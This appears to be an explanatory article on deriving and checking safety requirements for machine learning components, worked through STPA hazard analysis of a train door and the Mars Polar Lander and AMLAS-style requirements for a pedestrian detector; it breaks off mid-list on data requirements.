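# Deriving safety requirements for machine learning components from hazard analysis, and checking them with checklists, consistency checks and standards

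## What is a hazard analysis, and why does a learned component need one?

Hazard analysis is a safety engineering method in which engineers start from the accidents a system must not cause, work back to the states and behaviour that would lead to them, and write requirements that forbid that behaviour or remove its causes. Designers of aircraft, reactors, railways and medical devices rely on it. Many of those systems now contain a component that was trained on data instead of programmed by hand, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images or screens X-rays for cancer. An analyst cannot determine how such a component will behave by reading its code or a wiring diagram. Deriving safety requirements for learned components, and checking that they meet them, is a young branch of safety engineering.

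### The vocabulary, on one example

A car's automatic emergency brake illustrates most of the terms. A camera films the road, a trained model detects pedestrians, and software applies the brakes when the car is about to hit one.

The *loss* is a dead or injured pedestrian. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches one of the two families of analysis described below, define a loss as anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include property damage or a failed mission. US military standards call a loss a mishap.

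A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the car is closing on a person with too little distance left to stop. The person may still jump clear, so a hazard does not always end in a loss. Hazards are treated separately from losses because engineers can control the system but not always its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot choose the wind or move the nearby city but can prevent a release of radioactive material. The brake can also create a second hazard, which is easy to forget, by stopping the car hard when the road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind.

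A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what the system, or one part of it, must or must not do so that a hazard does not arise. For the whole car, it is little more than the hazard restated as a rule, such as that the car must keep enough distance to stop. Requirements for a part are more specific. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the University of York's method for arguing that a trained part is safe: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The detector is an *ML component*, meaning the trained model together with the hardware and software that run it.

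All of this holds only within an *operating domain*, the conditions for which the designers built the system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a driving system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for the ML component of a pedestrian emergency braking system.

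The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft can have a different threshold in commercial service than in military use.

### Looking for the part that breaks

The older family of methods is failure-based, meaning that the analyst asks which parts can break and what happens when they do. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects of each failure on the rest of the system. In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with the unwanted event at the top and working down through the events that could produce it. The analyst joins these events with AND where all of them must happen and with OR where one is enough.

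If we know the probabilities of the events at the bottom of the tree, we can calculate the probability of the event at the top. Suppose the emergency brake has a camera and a radar, either of which can detect a pedestrian, and each fails on one journey in a thousand. The system cannot detect pedestrians only when both have failed. If the failures are independent, that happens on 1/1000 × 1/1000 of journeys, or one in a million. Now add a brake actuator that also fails on one journey in a thousand. Its failure alone is enough to stop the car from braking, so it joins the tree through an OR, and the chance that the car cannot brake for a pedestrian rises to about one in a thousand. Adding a second radar would be a waste of money, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the actuator.

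Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and often they are not. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose battery manufacturer had estimated that cell venting would occur once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had fans and valves to carry smoke out of the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them.

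A deeper limit is that a chain of failures contains only departures from intended or specified behaviour, so it leaves out anything the designers intended (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*). This does little harm for a valve or a relay, but it matters more for software, which executes whatever its programmers wrote, mistakes included, every time. Leveson and Thomas add that a failure probability makes sense only for random events, and that software errors and human decisions are not random.

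### Looking for unsafe control

Control-based analysis covers broken parts too, along with parts that all work as specified but cause harm together. Its best-known form, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a *process model*, its current picture of the process. If the process model is wrong, the controller can send a command that would be right in a different situation.

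The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on arrival at Mars on 3 December 1999. The investigating board published its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000), a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. Once a leg touched down, the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds or the craft might tip over. JPL reconstructed what probably happened:

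1. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The movement made the sensors give a brief false signal.
2. The landing software was already running. It read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown whenever two readings in a row were positive. No line of code cleared that record afterwards.
3. At 40 metres the radar reading unlocked the engine shutdown. A health check at that moment looked for sensors stuck in the "on" position, but the false signal had long passed and the sensors looked healthy.
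4. The software found the old touchdown record and cut the engines. The lander fell and struck the surface at 22 metres per second, about 50 miles per hour.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this sequence. The board still had "little doubt" about the cause. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, its confidence came partly from leg-deployment tests on an engineering model and on the lander's planned 2001 successor, which produced the same false signal.

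In Thomas's account, every component performed exactly as designed. The sensors picked up a vibration within their design limits and passed it on, as required, and the computer shut down the engines on a touchdown signal, as specified. In control-loop terms, the unsafe command was "disable the thrusters" while the craft was in the air, and the computer gave it because its process model showed the craft on the ground. The extra sensors offered no protection, because the designers let any one leg trigger the shutdown so that a dead sensor could not cause a missed touchdown. A false signal from any of the three legs was therefore enough to shut down the engines.

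The sources differ on whether there was a requirement that should have prevented this. According to JPL, engineers knew about the false signals and had required the software to ignore such events, but the requirement did not describe them, and the programmers did not account for them properly. Leveson and Thomas write that the behaviour was missing from the software requirements. They suggest that whoever wrote the requirements did not expect the software to be running so early; the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying immunity to transient signals. Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, adds that the sensors were wired incorrectly during the system test and that the team never repeated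 the test with the wiring corrected. Most likely, there was a general instruction to ignore false signals but no specific, testable requirement.

This case is weaker evidence against fault trees than advocates of control-based analysis tend to suggest. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL engineers drew up a fault tree for the descent that included a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The team then accepted the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing, and did not pursue the matter further. After the loss, another fault-tree analysis led reviewers to a second software error, in the logic for switching to a backup radio receiver, and JPL recommended drawing such trees before planning tests. A program with a missing line is also arguably a broken part. Still, the error was in the design from the start, and every copy of the software would have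 repeated it. A method that covers only what happens when a part stops meeting its specification gives an analyst little reason to doubt the specification.

### What changes when the part is learned

Engineers on the 2001 mission fixed the lander's error by adding one line that reset the touchdown record on every cycle. They could do this because the program was code that people had written and others could read.

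A trained network has no such line. Its behaviour comes from examples, and the National Academies conclude that the data are in effect its specification. Nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan, so that specification is always incomplete. For inputs that fall between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs will give suitably similar outputs. This assumption can fail in odd ways, as when a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

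Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a learned component and the explicit requirements they write down. In ordinary uses this gap is part of the appeal of machine learning, since a developer can train a model on thousands of examples of pedestrians without defining the word. But the gap is a serious problem for rare and dangerous events, because the data contain few of them and someone must still show that the system controls the risk they pose.

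A model that misses a pedestrian in heavy rain is still working as its training made it work. Safety engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*, meaning unsafe behaviour that comes from the limits of a design working as built. The lander's software was a rare case of this general kind, but such insufficiencies are normal in learned components because learned perception always has some error rate. Keeping the system inside its operating domain only partly solves the problem. A car restricted to freeways in good weather needs some way to recognise fog, and if it uses a trained model for that, the model will sometimes be wrong too.

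Average accuracy, the usual measure of a model's quality, hides the errors that matter. Training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by making the model more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones. If the rare cases then become common, the model makes many more errors. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems trained on patients at a university hospital and then moved to a hospital that serves, say, military veterans or a rural population.

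Even when the mix of cases is stable, an error count doesn't show how serious the errors are. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 has less impact than misreading it as 70. Suppose two models each see 10,000 signs that show 40, and each misreads 100. Both are 99% accurate, but the first reads all 100 as 30 and the second reads them as 70. A car that obeys the first model's readings may drive too slowly, while one that obeys the second's may drive 30 mph over the limit. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which includes experiments with the image classifier AlexNet, reports that signs showing 20 were frequently misread as 70. It also reports frequent confusion between school crossings and cycle crossings, which is generally less dangerous because both signs warn the driver to take care.

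To rank the errors a model can make in reading a speed limit sign, developers have to analyse the whole vehicle and its surroundings, not only the model. A car that suddenly slows to 30 on a fast road may be hit from behind. A misread limit matters more if the car sets its own speed by it than if the car only displays it to an attentive driver. Hawkins and colleagues write that engineers generally cannot measure risk directly from a model, so they must translate the safety requirement into quantities they can measure. They also warn against relying on a single quantity. An emergency braking system tuned only to brake for every person in its path could meet its target by braking all the time.

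When developers study a trained model's outputs, they may find kinds of error that nobody foresaw at the vehicle level. Hawkins and colleagues require them to feed these errors back into the hazard analysis.

### Three ways of holding a project to its requirements

Engineers use checklists, consistency checks and standards to check that people and systems meet requirements. A reviewer uses a checklist to find out whether the team considered something at all, such as the signals a sensor gives while a lander's legs unfold. An engineer uses a consistency check to test whether statements agree, such as whether the software's assumptions match the sensor's known behaviour, or whether a model's report of an empty road matches the radar. A standard sets out what a developer must show, and to whom. How much each method catches depends on what people put into it. The lander's written plan called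 for walkthroughs of the requirements, design, code and tests. The error in the backup-receiver logic went undetected in all of them, and JPL judged that reviewers could have found it in the design and code walkthroughs "if the right questions had been asked".

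## How does an analysis turn a possible accident into a requirement?

An analyst using STPA gets from an accident to a requirement in four steps. Leveson and Thomas set them out roughly as follows:

1. Define the losses and hazards. This produces a short list of each, and a requirement on the whole system for every hazard.
2. Draw the control structure. This produces a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what information comes back.
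3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some particular situation. This produces a table, and a first set of requirements on each controller.
4. Find the *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action could happen or why a safe command could go wrong on its way. This produces a second, more detailed set of requirements on sensors, timing, software and people.

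A train door is simple enough to take through all four. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, uses one whose doors open and close under the control of a computer. (He numbers only the last two steps, so his "Step One" is step 3 above.)

### Losses and hazards

Thomas starts with three ways in which someone could get hurt. A person could fall out of the train (L-1), a closing door could hit them (L-2), or they could be stuck inside during an emergency (L-3). The hazards are the states of the train that lead there:

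- H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: The doors open when the train is not in a station, or is out of line with the platform.
- H-3: Passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

None of these hazards mentions a sensor, a motor or a programming error. Leveson and Thomas treat "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard, and warn that an analyst who lists causes at this stage will overlook other causes later. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the doors operate unsafely" doesn't specify what the doors must not do. As a rule of thumb, a list of more than seven to ten hazards is too detailed. For a large system, the analyst can split a hazard into parts later. For instance, an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground may have braked too little, accelerated too much or steered badly.

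Negating a hazard gives a requirement on the whole system. For example, the train doors must not close on a person in the doorway. Leveson and Thomas call this a constraint, and they add a second form for cases where prevention fails: if the doors do close on someone, the system must detect it and let the person go. Neither form specifies a device. Requiring a light beam in the doorway at this point would rule out a pressure-sensitive door edge before anyone had compared the two.

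### The control structure

In its simplest form, the diagram for the train has a door controller above the doors, with commands running down and feedback running up. Thomas lists four commands that the controller can send: open, stop opening, close and stop closing.

The hazards then determine what information the controller needs. Because of H-1, its process model must include whether the doorway is clear. H-2 adds whether the train is moving and whether it is in line with a platform, and H-3 adds whether there is an emergency. Thomas argues that if any of these is missing, nobody can design the controller to give safe commands, however good its program is.

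Every item in the process model needs a signal to keep it up to date. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the unit that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. The unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs feedback, such as wheel speed, to detect when the aircraft is skidding. Sometimes the drawing alone shows a flaw, such as a controller that gives commands without the feedback it needs to choose them, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part.

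The diagram shows only that a command or signal has a route. The command may still fail to arrive, or the recipient may not obey it. The diagram can be very incomplete at first, since the next step can begin with just one controller, one command and one controlled process.

### Commands that lead to a hazard

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is necessary, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long. The last of these applies only to commands that have a duration. Thomas crosses the four ways with the two main door commands:

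| | Open | Close |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | Train has stopped at a platform: *not hazardous*. Emergency evacuation: H-3. Doors have closed with a person or object in the doorway: H-1. | Train is about to move: H-2. |
| The controller gives the command | Train is moving: H-2. Train is out of line with the platform: H-2. | Person or object is in the doorway: H-1. Emergency evacuation: H-3. |
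| The command comes at the wrong time | Before the train has stopped, or after it has started: H-2. Late at an ordinary stop: *not hazardous*. Late in an emergency: H-3. | Before passengers have finished getting on and off: H-1. After the train has started: H-2. |
| The command stops too soon | At an ordinary stop: *not hazardous*. At an emergency stop: H-3. | Before the doors are fully closed: H-2. |

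Thirteen of the sixteen entries lead to a hazard. The other three concern an ordinary stop at which the doors stay shut, open late or open only partway. Passengers may miss their station, but none of the analysis's three hazards arises, so Thomas marks these entries as not hazardous. He notes that the first, where the doors stay shut, would be marked differently if the analysis counted inconvenience to passengers.

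Some entries overlap. As Thomas notes in the table, opening the doors before the train has stopped is the same as opening them while it is moving. The overlap does no harm, because the four ways are meant to prompt the analyst.

Analysts fill in the table without considering how likely each case is. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping "train is moving" in the table even if a separate lock holds the doors shut above walking pace. The lock may fail or may not suit the situation, and engineers would not want the controller to send the command even if the lock always worked.

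They also claim that the four categories are "provably complete". That is plausible for the ways a command can go wrong, but it doesn't extend to the situations, which the analyst still has to think of. Thomas's table has no entry for a train that stops correctly at a platform and opens its doors on the other side, over the tracks. His example is deliberately simple and may not be meant to cover a train with doors on both sides, but an analyst could still fill in all eight cells and miss this case. It would probably help to follow the handbook's further advice to check what happens if a command's setting, such as an amount or a direction, is too low, too high or the wrong way round. Thomas's 2012 report also describes a more systematic way to generate situations, by combining the values in the process model.

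### Turning the entry around

Written out in full, an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation, and a link to a hazard. One entry from the table becomes:

*The train door controller provides the open command while the train is moving. [H-2]*

Its inversion is the first requirement on the controller:

*The train door controller must not provide the open command while the train is moving.*

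When withholding a command is dangerous, inverting the entry produces a requirement to provide it. For example, "Does not provide the open command during an emergency evacuation" becomes "must provide the open command during an emergency evacuation". Entries about timing produce requirements with a time limit that still has to be filled in. In their braking example, Leveson and Thomas write that the controller must brake within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and someone has to work out that number from the runway length and aircraft speed. For the train, the limit might be how long passengers can safely wait for the doors to open in a smoke-filled carriage.

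The inversion is mechanical, so the quality of the requirement depends on how well the analyst described the situation. A requirement that leaves the situation out, such as "must not open the doors", would be useless because opening the doors is the controller's job. The analyst should also describe the actual situation rather than the one in the controller's process model. If the entry read "provides the close command when its process model wrongly shows a clear doorway", the inverted requirement would forbid closing the doors on someone by mistake, but it would not cover a controller that detects the person and closes the doors anyway.

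Some of the resulting requirements apply to other parts of the train. One of Thomas's examples is that the train must not be able to start with a door open, which applies to whatever controls the motors.

### Why would the controller close the doors on someone?

A requirement such as "must not provide the close command while a person is in the doorway" doesn't specify how the controller should determine that a person is there. In the fourth step, analysts address this by working out what could cause the unsafe control action.

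The obvious cause is that the process model shows the doorway as clear when it is occupied. An engineer also needs to know why the model is wrong, because the remedy depends on the reason. Thomas lists several possibilities. The sensor may have failed, its signal may be late or corrupted, or the designers may have left out a signal that the controller needs.

Leveson and Thomas add causes in which the controller receives correct feedback. It may misinterpret that feedback, its program may be wrong, or another controller may send it an unsafe instruction. On a landing aircraft, for example, the wheel speed can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working. A brake controller that treats this reading as a sign that the aircraft has stopped will not brake.

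These causes call for different requirements. For the train, they might look like this:

| Cause | Who or what must change | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor has failed and keeps reporting a clear doorway | Sensor and controller | The sensor must report its own faults, and the controller must treat a doorway with a faulty sensor as occupied. |
| The reading arrives late | Timing of the whole loop | The doors must stop within a set time after a person enters the doorway. |
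| No sensor covers the lowest part of the doorway | Sensor | The sensor must detect a foot or a walking stick at floor level. |
| The controller checks the doorway only once, before the doors start to move | Software | The controller must keep checking until the doors are shut, and reopen them if someone steps in. |
| A guard closes the doors from a panel with no view of them | Staff and equipment | The guard must have a view of every doorway and must check it before closing the doors. |

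A rough calculation gives a number for the timing requirement. Suppose the edge of the door moves at 0.4 metres per second and the whole loop, from sensor to motor, takes half a second to respond. The door then travels 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 metres, or 20 centimetres, before it stops. If the engineers can accept only 5 centimetres, the loop must respond within 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125 seconds, which they then have to divide among the sensor, the controller and the motor.

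The third row looks easy for a light beam, since an engineer can measure where the beam runs. It is much harder for a camera with a trained model, because detection can depend on the shoe, the floor and the lighting.

The analysis treats human operators the same way as machines. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's brake control unit develops a fault and the crew receive a warning, but they leave the unit on because their operating procedures don't tell them to switch it off. The resulting requirement is to change the procedures. Leveson and Thomas recommend bringing in a human factors specialist for scenarios that depend on attention, habit or confusion about what the automation is doing.

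In a second kind of loss scenario, the controller gives a correct command that is not carried out properly. Leveson and Thomas describe a fatal case in which a maintenance worker on a military aircraft had set a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door from closing. People in the cockpit gave the command to close the door, but nothing happened. Several hours later the worker released the lock, the old command took effect, and the door killed him. To prevent this, the system also needed a rule to cancel any command it could not carry out at once, because a requirement that covers only the moment of the command would not have been enough.

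### From a list of causes to a procedure

How thoroughly these causes are explored has depended a good deal on the analyst. Analysts usually worked from a diagram of the control loop with typical problems written beside each part, such as "feedback delays", "component failures" and "conflicting control actions". They picked an unsafe control action and went round the loop looking for reasons it might happen.

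According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this point is to list single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure" or "loss of power", without a scenario that connects them. The result resembles a failure mode and effects analysis and misses accidents caused by a combination of factors. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) quotes practitioners who said that the table of unsafe control actions worked well, but that the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". Beginners got stuck, the results were repetitive, and reviewers had no good way of telling whether anything was missing.

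Thomas's newer procedure replaces the open question with four sentences for the analyst to complete. Each describes a different place in the loop where things go wrong. For the door that closes on a person, they would be:

- The feedback correctly shows a person in the doorway, and the controller gives the close command anyway.
- A person is in the doorway, and the feedback does not show it.
- The controller does not give the close command, but the door motor receives one.
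- The door motor receives no close command, but the doors close.

The last two are easy to miss when the search starts from the controller's mistakes. In both, the doors close on someone even though the controller meets its requirement. For example, the motor might receive a command from the guard's panel, or a loss of air pressure might let the doors slide shut.

The analyst looks for remedies at this level before going into detail. Limiting the motor's force and fitting soft door edges would reduce the harm in all four cases, whatever the cause. An earlier version of the slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), has the analyst refine a scenario further only if no solution has been found. This saves work and lets the analysis start before the detailed design exists.

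If more detail is necessary, the simplest approach is to ask the engineers who know the system. Thomas reports that on a real project this took under 15 minutes for one type of scenario. A more rigorous alternative is to go through each part of a standard controller model: its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, how it updates that model, operating modes and other inputs. To avoid duplication, an analyst explaining why a controller acted wrongly on correct feedback stops at the controller's boundary. If another input misled the controller, the analyst covers the source of that input under unsafe feedback.

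Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander, whose computer cut the engines while the craft was still in the air. He takes the unsafe-feedback sentence, in which the lander is in the air but the signal indicates touchdown, and assumes that no part has failed. A working sensor reports a touchdown whenever vibration exceeds a threshold, so the vibration must have exceeded it. The engineers then have to work out what could shake the legs that hard during the descent. Thomas's answers include the unfolding of the legs and the forces from the opening parachute. The resulting candidate requirements are to ignore touchdown signals before a set point in the descent, filter out very short ones, or use a sensor that does not rely on vibration.

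The sentence about correct feedback yields another requirement, that the software must not cut the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked this rule. Thomas's example explains the procedure well but is weak evidence that it works, because he knew the cause of the crash when he wrote it. A team in 1998 would have had to think of the legs on their own, although the procedure would at least have given them a specific question to answer.

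Thomas lists more rules and longer training as drawbacks of the procedure, and he is unsure whether the analysis itself takes longer. He also says that every application so far has uncovered overlooked scenarios. A second careful review of almost any design would probably find something, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the four sentences contributed.

### One chain from loss to test

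Leveson and Thomas have the analyst put a link in brackets after every item, pointing to the item it came from. These links are the traceability of the analysis. Here is one complete chain for the train, in which everything from the loss scenario down is an illustration:

| Item | Text | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L-2 | A closing door injures a person. | |
| H-1 | The doors close on a person in the doorway. | L-2 |
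| UCA-1 (unsafe control action) | The door controller provides the close command while a person is in the doorway. | H-1 |
| C-1 (controller requirement) | The door controller must not provide the close command while a person is in the doorway. | UCA-1 |
| LS-1 (loss scenario) | A person is in the doorway. Dirt covers the sensor, which reports a clear doorway. The process model therefore shows nobody there, and the controller provides the close command. | UCA-1 |
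| R-1 (sensor requirement) | The sensor must report a fault within one second when dirt blocks its view. | LS-1 |
| R-2 (controller requirement) | The controller must treat the doorway as occupied while the sensor reports a fault. | LS-1 |
| T-1 (test) | Cover the sensor with a dirty film, place a dummy in the doorway and request departure. The test passes if the sensor reports the fault in time and the controller does not provide the close command. | C-1, R-1, R-2 |

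In practice, these chains branch, because one hazard can lead to several losses and one requirement can prevent several hazards. The record is useful mainly when something changes. If the operator buys a different sensor, an engineer can start at R-1 and follow the links down to the tests that need repeating and up to the hazards and losses involved. Without the record, someone might see R-2 as an annoying rule that delays trains and remove it.

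R-2 causes a problem because it keeps the doors open whenever the sensor is dirty, and according to Thomas's table, failing to close the doors before the train moves leads to H-2. The train therefore also needs a rule that it cannot start with a door open. With that rule, a dirty sensor strands the train at the platform, so the operator will want a guard to be able to close the doors by hand. The guard becomes a new controller in the diagram, with a new command and a new unsafe control action, closing the doors on a passenger the guard cannot see. The analyst then has to go back to the second step and work forward again.

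### What the analysis can miss

Every step in the chain above is linked to the next, but the analysis could still miss a serious accident. For example, the doors could close on the strap of a passenger's bag, the controller could register them as shut, and the train could pull away and drag the passenger along the platform. None of Thomas's three losses covers this, because the passenger has not fallen out of the train, been hit by the door or become stuck inside. The table also omits the dangerous command, which is the command to depart, because it comes from outside the door controller.

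The main limit of the method is that an analyst finds only what the chosen losses, the system boundary and the control structure allow for. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the control structure diagram does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread between them. An analyst could easily miss a door motor that overheats and sets fire to the seat beside it.

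They reply that the steps are meant to be repeated and reviewed, and the method includes some ways to catch gaps. An unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards suggests that a hazard is missing. Reviewers check that each controller has the commands and feedback it needs for its responsibilities, and that every physical process has a controller. Later steps can also make up for some earlier errors. If the analyst draws a command as feedback by mistake, they will miss it in the third step but should find the same scenario in the fourth, which covers missing and delayed feedback.

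These checks work when a gap leaves a visible mismatch, and omitting the bag strap leaves none. Someone has to add it from accident reports or from years of working on platforms. Leveson and Thomas recommend involving people who design and operate the system, and they call their own most detailed guide to scenarios "almost surely incomplete". They are less cautious in their introduction, where they say that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development.

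Thomas makes a similar complaint about fault trees. He writes that the analyst finds the causes in their head and the tree only records them, so nobody can check that the list is complete. One of his examples is a fault tree for aircraft collisions that left out the case where an alert appears on the screen and the air traffic controller doesn't notice it. The same objection applies to STPA, but less strongly, because the analyst has to write down the losses and draw the control structure before looking for causes. A train guard who has never heard of STPA could look at the drawing and notice that the command to depart is missing.

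## How is a system requirement made specific enough to train and test a model?

In the earlier example requirement, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position. This is clear enough for a person, but a developer cannot train or test a model against it. The model receives a grid of pixels and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score. Someone still has to decide how closely a box must fit the pedestrian, how many images the model may get wrong, and in what light and weather it has to work.

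*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which presents a requirements framework for machine learning, states what this translation must achieve with a requirements engineering formula from the researchers Zave and Jackson: D, S ⊨ R. R is the requirement, or what people want from the world once the machine is in it, such as that the car does not hit anyone. S is the specification of what the machine itself must do, and D is a set of assumptions about the surroundings. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement is met. In the paper's driving example, the system makes a crossing safe by consistently detecting it and braking, provided the crossing is visible. If a parked van hides the crossing, the car may hit someone even though the model meets every numerical target in its specification.

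Engineers therefore need to write down the assumptions along with the numbers. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to add any unstated assumption to the description of the operating environment or turn it into a requirement, such as how often a sensor must be available.

### Which wrong outputs matter?

An analyst can extend the STPA steps described above to the model's outputs. For an automatic emergency brake, one unsafe control action is the controller not providing the brake command while a person is in the car's path. In one loss scenario, the controller's process model shows an empty road because the ML component reported one. The analyst then has to list the ways the output could be wrong. The table below gives illustrative examples, the last of which comes from the opposite unsafe control action, braking when nobody is there.

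| Wrong output | What the car may do | Quantity to limit |
|---|---|---|
| No box around a pedestrian in one image | Usually nothing dangerous, because the next image follows at once | Miss rate per image |
| No box in many images in a row | Brake late or not at all | Share of pedestrians missed for a set number of images |
| A box in the wrong place | Treat someone on the road as standing on the pavement | Position error |
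| A correct box that arrives late | Brake too close to the person | Time from image to output |
| A box where there is no pedestrian | Brake hard in front of a lorry | False detections per image or per kilometre |

Tightening one limit can make another harder to meet. If developers lower the confidence score at which a box counts as a detection, the model misses fewer pedestrians but also reports more where there are none.

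Researchers who publish methods rarely explain every step from hazard to model. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) survey the literature and describe a method by Husen and colleagues that combines six modelling techniques, including STPA, and links their elements in a matrix. Shahbeigi and Hawkins object that Husen's group does not give reasons for the links. Such a matrix can link a miss rate to a hazard without showing that the rate is low enough.

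### From an allocated requirement to numbers

In AMLAS, the York method introduced earlier, safety engineers first allocate a safety requirement to the ML component without naming any technology or metric. The allocation depends on the rest of the system. The requirement on the component can be less strict if a radar also detects pedestrians, or if a clinician reads every X-ray independently of the model. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers must allow for the weaknesses of human checks, such as automation bias (the tendency to accept what a usually reliable machine reports).

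Developers then turn the allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which must always cover both performance and robustness. Performance means measured results such as accuracy. Robustness means that the model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, perhaps because a road is flooded or a sensor has failed. In the pedestrian example, the developers first make "identify" more precise by requiring that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. They then arrive at four requirements:

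- The component determines the position of the specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position in each image.
- It identifies any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- It performs as required across the range of lighting that the system will meet.
- It identifies a person whatever their pose relative to the camera.

Five pixels cover a greater distance on the road the farther away the pedestrian is. For a camera with a 45-degree view and an image 752 pixels wide, they span about 28 centimetres at 50 metres but less than 6 centimetres at 10 metres.

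The figure of 0.93 is harder to interpret because accuracy normally counts false alarms as well as misses, and the requirement leaves open whether to count images or people. Hawkins and colleagues offer 0.93 as an example and do not derive it from a tolerable level of risk. The two robustness requirements contain no numbers, but a tester could apply the performance limits separately to each kind of lighting and each pose.

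AMLAS includes a step for checking, through expert review or simulation, whether the requirements would result in safe operation. For the simulation, engineers build a system that meets the requirements and test it. For example, they could use a stand-in detector that misses 7% of pedestrians and places the rest up to five pixels off, and see whether the car still stops in time. The result would depend heavily on whether the stand-in spreads its misses evenly or misses the same people in every image.

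### How rarely may the model miss someone?

Hawkins and colleagues name sources for a tolerable level of risk, including existing standards, the views of experts and users, and the performance of a system already in use. The following calculation uses invented figures to show how such a level becomes a limit on a model.

Assume that at most 1 crossing in 10 million may end in an unhandled miss, meaning that no part of the car detects the pedestrian. A second sensor catches 99% of the pedestrians the model misses, so 1 miss in 100 goes unhandled. If the model misses a share *p* of pedestrians, then:

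*p* × 0.01 = 1/10,000,000, so *p* = 1/100,000

The model may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. To claim with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials without a miss. This is because, if the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 trials. If the model misses once, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total. Without the second sensor, the model would have to meet the limit of 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million error-free trials.

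The second sensor must catch 99% of the pedestrians the model misses, not just 99% of all pedestrians. If heavy rain affects both sensors, the second might catch only 90% of those the model misses. The model would then have to miss no more than one pedestrian in a million, and the tester would need about 3 million trials to check this.

Combining many images of the same person might achieve such low rates, but this depends on how independent the model's errors are, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. The AMLAS figure of 0.93 can be read as a 7% chance of missing a pedestrian in any one image. If the car takes ten images before it must brake and the errors are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is 0.07¹⁰, or about 3 in a trillion. That is over three million times better than the limit of 1 in 100,000. If the errors always coincide, the chance is still 7%, which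 is 7,000 times worse than the limit.

Real errors fall somewhere in between, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a model that misses a person in one will probably miss them in the next. Even a small group of people whom the model never detects would account for most of the missed pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 1,000 wears clothing that the model cannot recognise from any angle, the car misses at least one pedestrian in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit, while the accuracy per image barely changes. Repeated images of the same people also make the test less informative, since 300,000 images of 300 people are much closer to 300 independent trials than to 300,000.

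*CUBICS* (2026) presents a framework that estimates a component's performance separately for different situations. It suggests collecting the data in "shadow mode", where the model runs in a vehicle without influencing it. According to *CUBICS*, complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required in industry today, and developers give numbers for selected components and argue qualitatively for the rest.

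### Requirements on the data

Because the training data act as a model's specification, AMLAS has the developers derive data requirements from the ML safety requirements. There are four kinds:

- *Relevance* means that the data match the operating domain. Images for a car's detector must come from the height and angle of the car's own camera, which excludes aerial views.
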